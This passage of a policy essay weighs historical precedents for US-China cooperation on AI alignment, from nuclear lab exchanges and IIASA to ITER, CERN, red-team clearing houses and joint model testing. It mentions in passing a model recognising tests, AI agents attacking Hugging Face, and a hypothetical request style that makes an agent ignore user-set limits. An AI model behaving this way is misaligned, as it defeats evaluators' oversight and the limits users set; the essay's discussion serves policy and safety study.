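The State Department had authorised a laboratory exchange in July. The head of the Chinese laboratory could approve foreign visits and scientific work himself, as long as no foreign officials took part. Officials from six parts of the US government supervised the exchange and limited it to subjects such as protecting nuclear material, export controls and verification. Joint projects began only in 1997.

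The main result was a demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how locks, sensors and accounting systems could work together to protect nuclear material. Hecker had hoped to work more closely with the weapons laboratory, but he found that the American restrictions made him lose the relationships he had built there.

In 2004, Hu Side, a senior Chinese weapons scientist, told him that only about 100 of the weapons laboratory's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related activities. Hu was willing to cooperate on those subjects but wanted to go well beyond them into fundamental science, where cooperation would improve the laboratory's research more cheaply than working alone.

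In 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs. American officials discouraged further contacts, the Chinese government ended them, and the laboratory exchange has never recovered.

A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified information about several American warheads through espionage. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate assessment of scientific contacts, which might also bring benefits. Stanford scholars found factual errors and unjustified conclusions in the Cox Report. The public evidence does not establish how much the stolen information helped China.

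An informant gave the CIA evidence of the theft in 1995, two years before the joint projects began, so the theft is not evidence that the joint programme leaked secrets. The leak could still have happened during earlier visits, though Hecker notes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

Attempts to revive the exchange failed over a Chinese general's demand that Washington state in writing that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the American nuclear weapons agency could get agreement on "legal" but not on "mutually beneficial". The Cox Report had also humiliated Chinese scientists at home, where many people now believed the scientists had stolen their achievements.

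Civilian work lasted longer. American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a joint training centre for nuclear security opened near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says competition has since derailed official engagement. NTI helped organise an unofficial dialogue at the centre in July 2026.

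Hecker believes the exchanges improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. Elsewhere he admits he does not know how much the weapons complex adopted after contact ended, so his claim about all sites is partly a guess.

He also rejects the idea that China built its arsenal mainly by theft, and argues that its scientists wanted to learn how Americans did research more than they wanted any particular secret. They studied how American laboratories trained people and combined experiments with computer models, and China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratory along similar lines. Officials can hardly stop visitors from picking up this kind of knowledge in a good laboratory, even if they check every document for warhead designs.

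### Information barriers

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for inspectors to check secret objects without learning classified information. The two countries planned to put plutonium from dismantled weapons under IAEA inspection, so the agency needed to confirm that a sealed container held such plutonium. But detailed measurements could reveal how the weapon worked to the agency's inspectors, who come from many countries.

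An information barrier let inspectors check plutonium in a closed container without seeing the measurements. Detectors next to the container measure its radiation. The energies of the gamma rays show which types of plutonium are present, and the neutrons help to estimate the amount. A computer in a shielded cabinet checks whether the results meet agreed criteria, for example that the plutonium is weapons-grade and weighs more than a set minimum. The inspector sees only a green or red light. Opening the cabinet cuts the power and erases the measurements.

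The host must be sure that the equipment leaks nothing. A hidden memory chip could store the measurements, and even small changes in the timing of a light could carry information. The host therefore wants to examine every part before use and keep the equipment afterwards.

The inspector, by contrast, worries that equipment supplied or modified by the host may show a green light for a box of scrap metal. The inspector can test the equipment on ordinary plutonium with known properties, and on an object that ought to fail. The host could also provide several identical machines, so that the inspector can choose one at random for the measurement and take another apart.

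Even with these checks, each side would like to be the last to inspect the machine, but the host will not let the inspector take it away for examination once it has measured a secret object. Designers reduced this problem by making the equipment as simple as possible, so that experts from both sides could understand all of it.

Engineers built and demonstrated prototypes, and the participants drafted a model legal agreement. The initiative ended in 2002 without any country adopting the system. The engineers had made good progress on the technical problem, but the governments had lost interest in the inspections the system was meant to support.

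### What carries over to AI

Permissive action links are the most encouraging precedent for sharing between hostile countries, because the United States shared the idea during one of the worst periods of the Cold War. It could do so because sharing the idea required almost no contact. A simple alignment method can likewise spread through a published paper, so a joint research platform would add little. A method that depends on months of experience with a company's unreleased models is more like the later, complex locks that Ding has in mind.

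However, some alignment methods make a model more capable, whereas a PAL does not make a bomb more powerful. The lock could still lead to risk compensation, since a commander might station weapons closer to a border if nobody there can fire them without permission.

The closer exchanges with the Soviet Union and Russia took place when relations were improving. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms made the Joint Verification Experiment possible, and the laboratory work came after the Soviet Union ended. These exchanges show what rivals can do as relations improve, but they are weak evidence about whether the United States and China could share a laboratory while competition intensifies.

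The Joint Verification Experiment suggests a sensible way for American and Chinese teams to compare their tests of a public model. If they watched each other work, they could find out why their scores differed, much as the nuclear scientists could compare instruments at the test sites. Each side would also learn how far to trust the other's later reports.

But alignment, unlike nuclear yield, has no agreed unit. Rock also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, whereas a model may recognise a test, as Claude 4.6 did. Calibration on one model may also be useless for the next, because developers change their models every few months, while the Kazakh rock stayed the same for decades. The treaty was ratified three years after the agreement to hold the nuclear experiment. An equally long process for AI that ended in the autumn of 2026 would have begun when OpenAI's leading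 model was GPT-4.

Nuclear and AI laboratories also differ in ownership. The nuclear laboratories worked for their governments, which could order them to admit foreign scientists. In AI, a company would usually have to agree too, and it may fear its American competitors as much as its Chinese ones. But companies can publish a safety method without waiting for six government departments to approve it.

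Information barriers address a problem that AI developers also have, since an evaluator may need to learn something about a model without seeing its weights. Secure enclaves are one way to attempt this. But the plutonium equipment checked a few fixed properties with simple parts, while a useful alignment test may require thousands of changing questions and runs on extremely complex chips. This complexity would create more places where the host's secrets could leak and where the inspector would have to look for tampering. A leak would also do more harm, because stolen weights work on any suitable computers, while a country that learns a warhead's design still needs plutonium and a factory.

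In the Chinese case, when the accusations came, the American government was unwilling to say that it had gained anything from the exchange. Participants in a joint AI programme could prepare for similar accusations by recording from the start what each side showed the other, what it refused to show and what it learned. These records would not stop a determined politician, but they would give officials evidence if they wanted to defend the programme.

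Exchanging protocols and incident reports, as RAND prefers, would avoid many of these risks. Hecker's experience suggests a drawback to such a narrow exchange. Washington's short list of permitted subjects left out much of the science that Hu's laboratory hoped to share, and the Americans lost their close ties with its researchers. AI researchers might likewise want a programme to cover more than protocols and incident reports.

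It is much harder to say whether any of the exchanges prevented a disaster. No country has had an unauthorised nuclear detonation, not even China, which the United States refused to help with permissive action links (PALs). Soviet officers might have kept their weapons under control even without the American idea, and thieves might have failed to steal Russian plutonium even without American fences. The exchanges show that rivals can cooperate on safety without giving up their main secrets, but the historical record does not show how much they reduced the risk of accidents, which a government would need to know to judge whether a similar bargain over AI is worthwhile.

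## Shared institutes and large research facilities

Rival states have also jointly run civilian research institutions with permanent staff, a common budget and rules about who owns the results. These institutions are more like the AI laboratory that Ho and colleagues propose than the weapons-laboratory exchanges are, and some have survived wars between their members.

### An institute for both sides of the Cold War

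The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, is the closest precedent for a shared alignment institute. Scientific organisations from the American and Soviet blocs founded it in October 1972. Its field, systems analysis, uses mathematical models to study large, complicated problems, such as how a country will meet its energy needs. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) gives a detailed history of the institute. McDonald worked there and relied mainly on American documents, so his account is friendly and covers Soviet motives less fully.

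President Lyndon Johnson's advisers proposed the institute in 1966 as one of several ways to soften the Soviet government through contact with the West. In public, the negotiators spoke almost entirely about research. McDonald doubts that either the political or the scientific purpose would have been enough alone. Influential people on both sides believed that the Americans had something to teach about systems analysis and that everyone would benefit if the Soviets learned it. Alignment research might allow a similar bargain, but sharing it would carry a greater risk of capability spillover than sharing better models of traffic or pollution did.

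The negotiations took six years, partly because Moscow wanted East Germans to take part and Washington did not recognise their state. The negotiators solved this by making the institute non-governmental, with twelve scientific organisations as its members. Governments still funded the institute. In IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*, a participant recalls that the American money went from the National Science Foundation, a government agency, to the non-governmental National Academy of Sciences.

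The two sides divided money and control evenly. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of a planned $3 million budget, and the other members shared the rest. Decisions needed a three-quarters majority, or nine of the twelve founding members. Seven were Western or Japanese and five came from the Soviet bloc, so neither side could decide anything alone. An American ran the institute and a Soviet official chaired its council.

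Mutual suspicion made the first years awkward. A Soviet deputy had to countersign every cheque, but he was often in Moscow while the first director, Howard Raiffa, was in Massachusetts. Raiffa avoided the rule by using a separate fund from the Ford Foundation. He also had to persuade Western scientists to come to Vienna, which the Americans consulted beforehand had ranked very low as a location. Salaries were below American levels, so the National Science Foundation funded supplements. An alignment institute would have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for staff, and no science agency could easily cover the difference in pay.

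IIASA did no confidential research and avoided military strategy. Soviet-bloc and Japanese members first wanted to approve publications in advance, but they settled for a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own. Under these rules there was little for a spy to steal, and Raiffa, the first director, never locked his office. An alignment institute with the same rules could not study unreleased models or unfixed weaknesses.

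In 1970 Soviet negotiators hinted, in a confidential note, that they might join the institute only if it was exempt from the American embargo on computer exports to the Soviet Union. The Americans chose not to take the hint seriously, and the Soviets let the matter drop. A similar dispute would be much harder to avoid today. Chinese negotiators would have less reason to let the matter drop, because many alignment experiments need the advanced chips that the United States keeps from China.

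### How American membership survived

The Reagan administration shifted US policy towards Moscow from contact to pressure, and in 1981 the National Science Foundation decided to stop funding IIASA on the grounds that other programmes mattered more, the Soviets did not give enough in return, and the research was poor. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration then removed it from the next budget and added national security to its reasons. Congress again rejected the original three reasons but left the judgement about security to the president.

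Security officials had probably been involved from the start. The National Science Foundation's *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1981), a memorandum from its director to the secretary of state, cites only tight budgets and other priorities. But it acknowledges a classified memorandum on the withdrawal that the secretary of state had received three weeks earlier. That same year a British magazine accused the institute's Soviet secretary of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it and resigned at once.

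In March 1982 the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, confirmed the decision to leave. He complained that the Soviets had abused the institute and said that staying would be inappropriate after Poland imposed martial law, which had nothing to do with IIASA's work.

The complaint about quality is the weakest of these reasons. The National Science Foundation commissioned outside reviews in 1976 and 1979, and both supported further funding. The security complaint is harder to judge. McDonald reports that some people think the classified evidence fully justified the withdrawal, while others call it an embarrassment to American intelligence. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed classified documents and still wanted to stay. Leaving was also an easy way to punish Moscow. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows, who opposed the decision, put the annual American contribution at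 $2.3 million.

The institute's non-governmental form did not stop the National Academy from giving notice that it would leave after Keyworth's letter, but it did allow another private organisation to take the American seat. A group of the institute's American supporters, including Raiffa, approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in Massachusetts, which became the new member in January 1983. It raised $1.15 million for that year, 57 per cent of what it owed. The other members tolerated the shortfall, and the Soviet organisation paid as much as it had the year before.

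The other memberships were fragile too. Britain's Royal Society left, and the engineers' body that offered to replace it could not find the money. The Soviet leadership decided to withdraw in 1982, but the official who had negotiated the institute's creation organised a campaign to reverse the decision and won over Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. McDonald thinks that an institute with only two members would have been much less likely to survive. This is a good argument for including the European Union and others in any body that the United States and China share.

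Washington's attitude changed as the Cold War ended. The White House's *U.S. Participation in the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)* (1990) records President Bush's conclusion that the institute did useful work and posed no security concerns "at present". According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*, full federal funding resumed in 1992, and the National Academies took back the membership in 2003.

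The same arrangement might work for AI, with a university or a foundation holding the American seat while the government stays away. But the government would have to allow it, as the administration did in 1982 when it promised neither to help nor to oppose the search for a new member. Private donors can replace public money, but no academy could keep the membership if an administration made it illegal for Americans to take part.

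IIASA still exists, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists member organisations from 19 countries and regions, including rivals such as the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. The European Union is not a member, but several of its countries are, and it funds many IIASA projects. The institute also works with Google DeepMind, though their work together is on mapping forests.

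IIASA's membership contributions fell from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025, about a quarter of its income. Grants and contracts made up for the fall, and staff gave up some of their pay or benefits. China will double its contribution from 2026, which will help the budget but could make the institute look less neutral in Washington. IIASA rates disruption by outside political and financial decisions as its greatest risk.

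### ITER's parts, patents and delays

ITER, the fusion reactor in France, is based on a treaty, unlike IIASA. Its members are the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Representatives of all seven met in June 2026, more than four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to ITER (2026), Europe pays almost half of the construction costs because it is the host, and the other six share the rest equally. That is roughly 9 per cent each.

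Members make about nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings, Nuclear Engineering International reports. A government can therefore spend the money on its own factories and train its own engineers to make the parts. A member's departure would be disruptive, because the others would have to find a new supplier for parts that nobody else may have made. But the parts must fit together, so a delay in one country can delay the whole project.

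The members also agreed in advance on who would own the results. *Article 10 Information and Intellectual Property* of the ITER Agreement obliges them to treat one another equally and to share what they generate as widely as appropriate. Scientific results become public after a reasonable delay, which leaves time to apply for patents. A member owns what it invents but must license it to the others. According to ITER, the licence is free and permanent for publicly funded fusion research. Companies that want to sell products based on the technology need a commercial arrangement.

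This division suits fusion, because nobody yet sells fusion power. In AI, the main users of a safety method would be companies with products on the market, so a licence that covered only public research would be of little use to OpenAI or DeepSeek. If both companies received a free licence, each government would be paying to improve a foreign company's product, and some legislators would object.

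ITER has held its members together, but it is very late. Under its 2010 schedule, it was to create its first plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place) in November 2019 and begin fusing deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen best suited to producing energy, in March 2027. At the end of 2011, ITER's council still considered the project on time, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER remains on track*. An article reposted by Energy Bulletin reports that by 2016 the first plasma had slipped to December 2025 and the council wanted another €4 billion for what was then an €18 billion project.

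The current plan, Baseline 2024, drops the early plasma in favour of a more complete machine. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* puts the first fusion, using deuterium alone, in 2035. Fusion of deuterium with tritium is planned for 2039, about twelve years later than in the 2010 schedule. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said in July 2024 that the new plan would add about €5 billion to the cost. The project's total cost is hard to give because each member builds its parts at its own prices.

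Construction has gone better since then. ITER (2025) describes the project as somewhat ahead of its new schedule and spending less than planned. Workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they placed the seventh on 25 and 26 November and that the last two should follow by mid-2027.

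A twelve-year delay need not ruin a fusion project, because the physics will be the same in 2039, but an alignment institute that opened twelve years late would miss the period that worries most of its supporters. Bucknall and colleagues note that private fusion companies may overtake ITER. A slow intergovernmental AI project would face much stronger private competition.

### The space station and the Wolf Amendment

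Americans and Russians have kept working together on the International Space Station through worse crises than those of the 1980s. The United States invited Russia into the project in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers employed at home. Neither country could easily run the station alone, because the Russian section's engines keep it in orbit and the American section's solar panels supply most of the electricity.

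After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the International Space Station. NASA and Roscosmos continued to carry each other's astronauts after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Abandoning the partnership could have endangered the crew and lost a very expensive laboratory, so both governments had a strong reason to preserve it. The cooperation did not spread to other subjects, and NASA's other projects with Russia mostly ended.

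China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, named after Congressman Frank Wolf, has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese companies. Wolf was worried about espionage and objected to China's human rights record. Congress renews the ban each year in NASA's budget. Exceptions are possible if Congress authorises them, or if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no officials responsible for human rights abuses.

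The amendment does not forbid multilateral meetings or projects. A similar law that would block an alignment institute shared only by the United States and China might therefore not apply to one with twenty member countries.

China completed its own space station, Tiangong, in 2022. It might have built one anyway, and the amendment may have protected some American technology. But the United States and China now have separate stations and nothing in orbit that requires them to cooperate. Their AI industries are closer to this arrangement than to the Russian-American one.

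### CERN's two decisions about Russia

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that inspired the "CERN for AI" proposals, cut most of its ties with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had never been a member state, but its institutes worked at CERN under a cooperation agreement and had helped build the laboratory's detectors. In December 2023 the CERN Council, where the member states vote, confirmed that it would let the agreement expire because of the war, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024. Hundreds of scientists from Russian institutes lost access, although some stayed by taking posts at institutes in other countries.

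The Council nevertheless kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union and its allies founded the institute in 1956, and it is legally an international organisation, so CERN could treat it differently from Russia's national institutes. Ukraine objected, with some reason, since Russia hosts the institute and pays most of its budget.

Both decisions are relevant to the design of an AI institute. Russian teams had delivered valuable equipment to CERN, but it stayed in the detectors when the teams left, and the laboratory could operate without the Russians. Contributions in kind probably best protect a partner's place in a project while the other partners are still waiting for the parts. Russia has much more security in a space station that needs Russian engines every few weeks than in a finished detector.

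The exception for Dubna shows the value of an international legal identity. If Chinese scientists joined an alignment institute through a body with members from many countries, Western governments would find it easier to keep them in the institute during a crisis. But critics might accuse those governments of working with a body that was effectively Chinese.

### The US-China Clean Energy Research Center

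The US-China Clean Energy Research Center tested whether an agreement on who would own inventions could get companies from rival countries to develop them together. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced it in November 2009. It had no common building, and teams in both countries worked on cleaner coal, electric vehicles and energy-efficient buildings. Its budget for the first five years was $150 million. Each country provided half, and the US government and American participants split the US share.

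American companies were afraid of losing their technology in China. The two countries already had a general Science and Technology Agreement, but the new centre added a Technology Management Plan for each field, which the participants approved before they shared much. Participants kept the technology they brought with them and whatever they invented alone. They shared the rights to joint inventions and could agree on licence terms before starting a project.

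Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University, who studied the centre, found that its participants invented very little together, so the dispute that the plan had settled in advance hardly ever arose. The partners may still have distrusted one another and kept their best ideas out of the joint projects, or they may have divided the work so that each team solved its own part of a problem at home. Even so, the rules may have been needed to persuade companies to join.

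Patents are a poor measure of success for an alignment institute, because many of its most useful results would be tests or reports of failed fixes, which nobody would patent. Its members would need to agree on matters such as who tells a developer about a flaw and how long everyone waits before publishing it. The clean energy centre's experience suggests that good rules on these matters would remove an excuse for not taking part, but would not lead members to contribute good ideas.

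### Conditions for survival

Five features seem to have helped these institutions survive bad relations, though none worked every time. The table compares each with what an alignment institute could offer.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it failed or mattered less | Could an alignment institute meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interdependence | Neither the US nor Russia can easily run the space station alone | CERN kept running without Russia | Hardly: partners can copy software, and most advanced chips come from American companies |
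| Distance from military use | IIASA avoided strategy, and ITER works on energy | The US still cited national security when it left IIASA | Partly: it could leave out weapons and cyberattacks, but armies use the same models |
| Neutral host | Austria was acceptable to both Cold War blocs | Switzerland's neutrality did not keep Russia in CERN, and ITER survives in a member's territory | Yes: Austria and Singapore are plausible |
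| Non-governmental membership | A private academy took over the American seat at IIASA | Britain's replacement member found no money | Yes for universities and academies, but they would still need legal permission |
| Agreed ownership | ITER's members license results to one another | The clean energy centre produced few joint inventions | Yes for published methods, but not easily for companies' models |

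There are too few of these institutions to tell how much each condition contributed, and some of the conditions occur together. IIASA, for example, was neutral, civilian and non-governmental, so its survival does not show which of these features saved it.

Physical interdependence would be the hardest thing to arrange in an alignment institute. Even if the partners divided a task, with American engineers running the computers and Chinese engineers writing the tests, either side could keep a copy of the other's work and continue alone. If the institute relied on American chips, only the Chinese side would depend on its partner, which Beijing would have good reason to dislike.

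An institute can distance itself from military use partly through its choice of subjects. For example, it could study why models deceive their users without touching biological weapons. IIASA's council was even more cautious at first, rejecting a summer exercise on the law of the sea in 1974 as too political. However, harmless work does not fully protect an institute from losing members. Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations* lists the Pan American Institute of Geography and History, which publishes journals on subjects such as maps and archaeology.

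The remaining conditions are achievable. Academies from the United States, China and several European countries could set up a small institute in Vienna to study open-weight models and publish everything it found. They might even start it within IIASA, where most of them are already members. Such an institute could probably survive considerable hostility between governments.

### Survival and useful research

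A serious objection to copying IIASA is that nearly every feature that protected it also kept it away from the subjects on which the blocs were competing. An institute can survive because its work matters too little for anyone to close it. An alignment institute built the same way could publish respectable papers for fifty years without affecting the systems that developers release.

IIASA's record is mixed. The American demographer James Vaupel and the Russian mathematician Anatoli Yashin met there in 1981 and wrote at least thirteen papers together before they left. The institute also produced well-regarded research on insect damage to North American forests. In 1983 Soviet scholars used one of its conferences to begin publicly discussing an economist whose theories Stalin had condemned. Outside reviewers regularly found weak projects as well as good ones. Improving relations was half of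 the institute's purpose, but McDonald sees little evidence that what individuals learned about the other side systematically reached their governments' policymakers.

CERN has produced the most celebrated science of the institutions described here, including the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, in which Russian physicists took part. Despite this success, CERN later ended its agreement with Russia, and its research has continued. ITER, by contrast, has kept all its members but has not yet produced a plasma.

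Supporters of a joint alignment institute can reply that its survival has some value, because scientists who already know each other can begin urgent work quickly if governments suddenly want it. IIASA, by contrast, took six years to negotiate even with support from both leaders. But the institute would be of little use in an emergency if its members had worked only on old models.

The founders could reduce the risk of the institute becoming harmless but irrelevant by giving it a fixed term and a practical test. They might ask after three years whether any developer in either country had changed a model because of its findings, and close it if none had. IIASA gave its projects limited lifetimes and its researchers fixed contracts, and at the end of the Cold War its council seriously considered declaring success and disbanding. Since 1993 outside committees have reviewed a third of IIASA's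 research each year, so each programme is reviewed every three years, but an alignment institute would need reviews much more often.

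## Sharing findings and test results

Rivals that don't want a shared institute could keep their researchers and computers at home and exchange only what they learn. They could write a common assessment of the published evidence, pass red-team findings to one another through a clearing house, or test the same model and compare results. No company would have to send an unreleased model abroad.

### A common assessment of the evidence

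The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to give governments, including rival ones, a shared account of what researchers know about the risks of advanced AI. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 requested it. An interim version came out in 2024, followed by the first full edition in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026.

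Yoshua Bengio chairs the team of more than 30 writers behind the International AI Safety Report, which makes no policy recommendations. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the writers then send a full draft to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility, so governments cannot veto the wording. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Skipping that step makes the work faster, but a government that dislikes a conclusion can truthfully say it never agreed to it.

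Governments choose the members of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. The British government's list of members, dated July 2025, covers 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the EU an adviser from its AI Office, and the United States a lawyer from the Commerce Department. The 2026 edition omits the United States and lists the other 29 countries.

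The US government had no nominee for the 2026 edition, but many Americans took part as individuals. Researchers from Stanford and Harvard helped write it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. On the Chinese side, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua were senior advisers, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers, and the government had a nominee. No Chinese AI developer appears among the reviewers.

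The UN General Assembly created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, who serve as individuals, so the panel answers to nearly every country in the world. It also covers a wider subject than the report by Bengio and colleagues, who limited their second edition to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition had covered. The narrower report is more useful for alignment research, but the UN panel has a better claim to speak for countries that build no frontier models.

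A common assessment can leak very little because its writers rely mostly on published work. For the same reason, developers learn little from it that their own staff could not have read already. It also dates quickly. The 2026 edition came out five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it could not cover the attack. A common assessment would mainly help a joint programme by establishing agreement on terms and on which problems are real. For example, the 2026 edition states that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so American and Chinese testers could start from that point without arguing about it.

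### One finding, from discovery to release

A clearing house would handle newer and more dangerous information. This office would receive red-team findings from its members, check them, and pass them to the people who can fix the problem. An imaginary case shows how it might work and who could abuse it.

Suppose a tester at a Chinese university discovers a style of request that makes an American company's AI agent ignore limits its user has set. It also works, though less reliably, on two Chinese models. The tester, or anyone who can read her notes, could use the discovery for an attack. Her employer or government might also prefer to keep it to themselves.

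She decides to report it, and begins by removing identifying data, such as users' names, account numbers and details of her own laboratory's computers. Staff at the clearing house then check the record for anything she missed, which a dishonest employee could sell or pass to a government. If she also removes the model's version or settings, the developer cannot repeat the test.

The staff then give the finding a *severity rating* based on how much harm the weakness could do, how much skill an attacker would need, and how many models have it. They could start from a scale that the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI are working on for the release of open-weight models. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* describes its three levels: green models are safe to release in full, yellow ones need a gradual or restricted release, and the developer holds back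 red ones until someone has reviewed them. A member could manipulate the ratings by exaggerating a small flaw to delay a competitor's product, or by playing down a serious one that its own intelligence service is using. Raters from a third country would make this harder.

The clearing house then gives *notice to the affected developers*, telling all three on the same day so that none gets a head start. But because the same method works on all their models, the American company now has a method that works against Chinese models, and the two Chinese companies have one that works even better against an American model. Any of them could tell its government. Chinese rules require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the state, and American intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret for their own use.

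The developers then get *a delay for repair*. People who find flaws in ordinary software often allow 90 days. A fixed period works less well for AI, because a developer may block the reported requests within hours and then discover that a slightly different one still works. During the delay, anyone who knows about the weakness can attack systems that still have it. A developer could also keep asking for more time only to avoid embarrassment.

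Finally, the clearing house *releases the finding to its members*. They receive a description and a test for checking their own models, but perhaps not the requests that worked. Many organisations then know about the weakness, and any of them could exploit it against a company that is not a member or has been slow to fix it. The staff could word each member's copy slightly differently, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the member that received it.

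The clearing house would have to start with voluntary contributions. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law in the United States specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Chinese officials have more power over companies, but many of the people with the technical skill to judge a finding work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 faces the same shortage of information.

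### What American companies already exchange

American companies already share red-team findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks.

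The agreement also bars members from using the information to build better products. They can use it to test their models, improve safeguards, detect attacks and do safety research. This is a sensible way to address capability spillover, but it depends on each member believing that the others will comply. An American company that suspected another of breaking the rule could at least complain to an American court. OpenAI would find it much harder to prove that Alibaba had used a finding to improve a product, and then to get a court to act.

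The Frontier Model Forum's members compete for the same customers, but according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, they had exchanged details of security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says this has made members' models safer. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many findings the companies shared, how serious they were or how quickly anyone acted on them.

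The Forum wants to bring in other frontier companies, but Chinese ones are unlikely to be among the first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that members have been using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to distil their models. Moonshot or DeepSeek would therefore be asking to join a group that monitors them. A clearing house for both countries would probably have to be a separate body, and its members would have to decide whether to share reports of distillation through it. I would leave those reports out, since the accused company would be a member.

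The Forum warns that companies will tell the group less if telling it about a flaw can trigger a legal duty to report that flaw. The EU could therefore take part in a clearing house through a scientific body that cannot impose penalties, and leave its AI Office out.

### Joint tests by the safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes has gone further with joint testing than anyone else and has published enough detail to show what goes wrong. The table summarises three exercises.

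| Date | Models | Languages | Subjects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of the tests | School mathematics, reading, performance across languages | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore |
| Published Feb 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks, cyberattacks | Singapore, Japan and United Kingdom (leading), Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea; some US analysis |
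| Published July 2025 | Two main models, unnamed | 9 in the fraud and leaks tests | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cyberattacks | The same countries and the EU, without the United States |

The pilot exercise in autumn 2024 is the most informative for rivals, because three teams separately ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on simple mathematics problems the model scored 96.4 per cent in the American team's tests, 94.8 in the British team's and 89.9 in the Singaporean team's.

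The teams had tested the same model on the same questions. To find out why their scores differed, they exchanged code and read one another's records of the model's answers. They traced the gap to two small choices. One was the limit on answer length, since a model that runs out of space may never reach its conclusion. The other was how the software picked out the final answer from the surrounding text. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, and all three teams' scores were within 1.6 points of one another.

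The reading test produced a larger gap between the teams. Some questions could not be answered from the text, which tested whether the model would make something up. The American team scored 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The Americans scored higher because they were better at eliciting good answers from the model, or put more effort into it. They had spent extra time improving their instructions and had told the model to reason step by step.

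These were friendly governments giving a harmless test to a public model, and their scores still differed by more than nine points. If an American and a Chinese team got scores that far apart on a test of cyberattack skills, each might suspect the other of cheating. To resolve the suspicion, they would have to share their code and records, as the three institutes did, which would reveal some of their elicitation methods.

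### What Inspect and Moonshot do

Two software tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, are meant to prevent some of these differences. Each lets a team write a test once and run it the same way on many models. The software sends the questions to the model, gives an agent whatever tools the test allows, passes the answers to a scoring program and saves the results. Inspect also lets testers in other countries review a run step by step afterwards.

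The tools help only if the teams agree on the settings. In the exercise published in February 2025, the members agreed on settings for the cybersecurity tests before starting. They set the amount of randomness in the model's answers, allowed it at most 100 messages per task and gave it ten attempts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing in advance saved a lot of time later.

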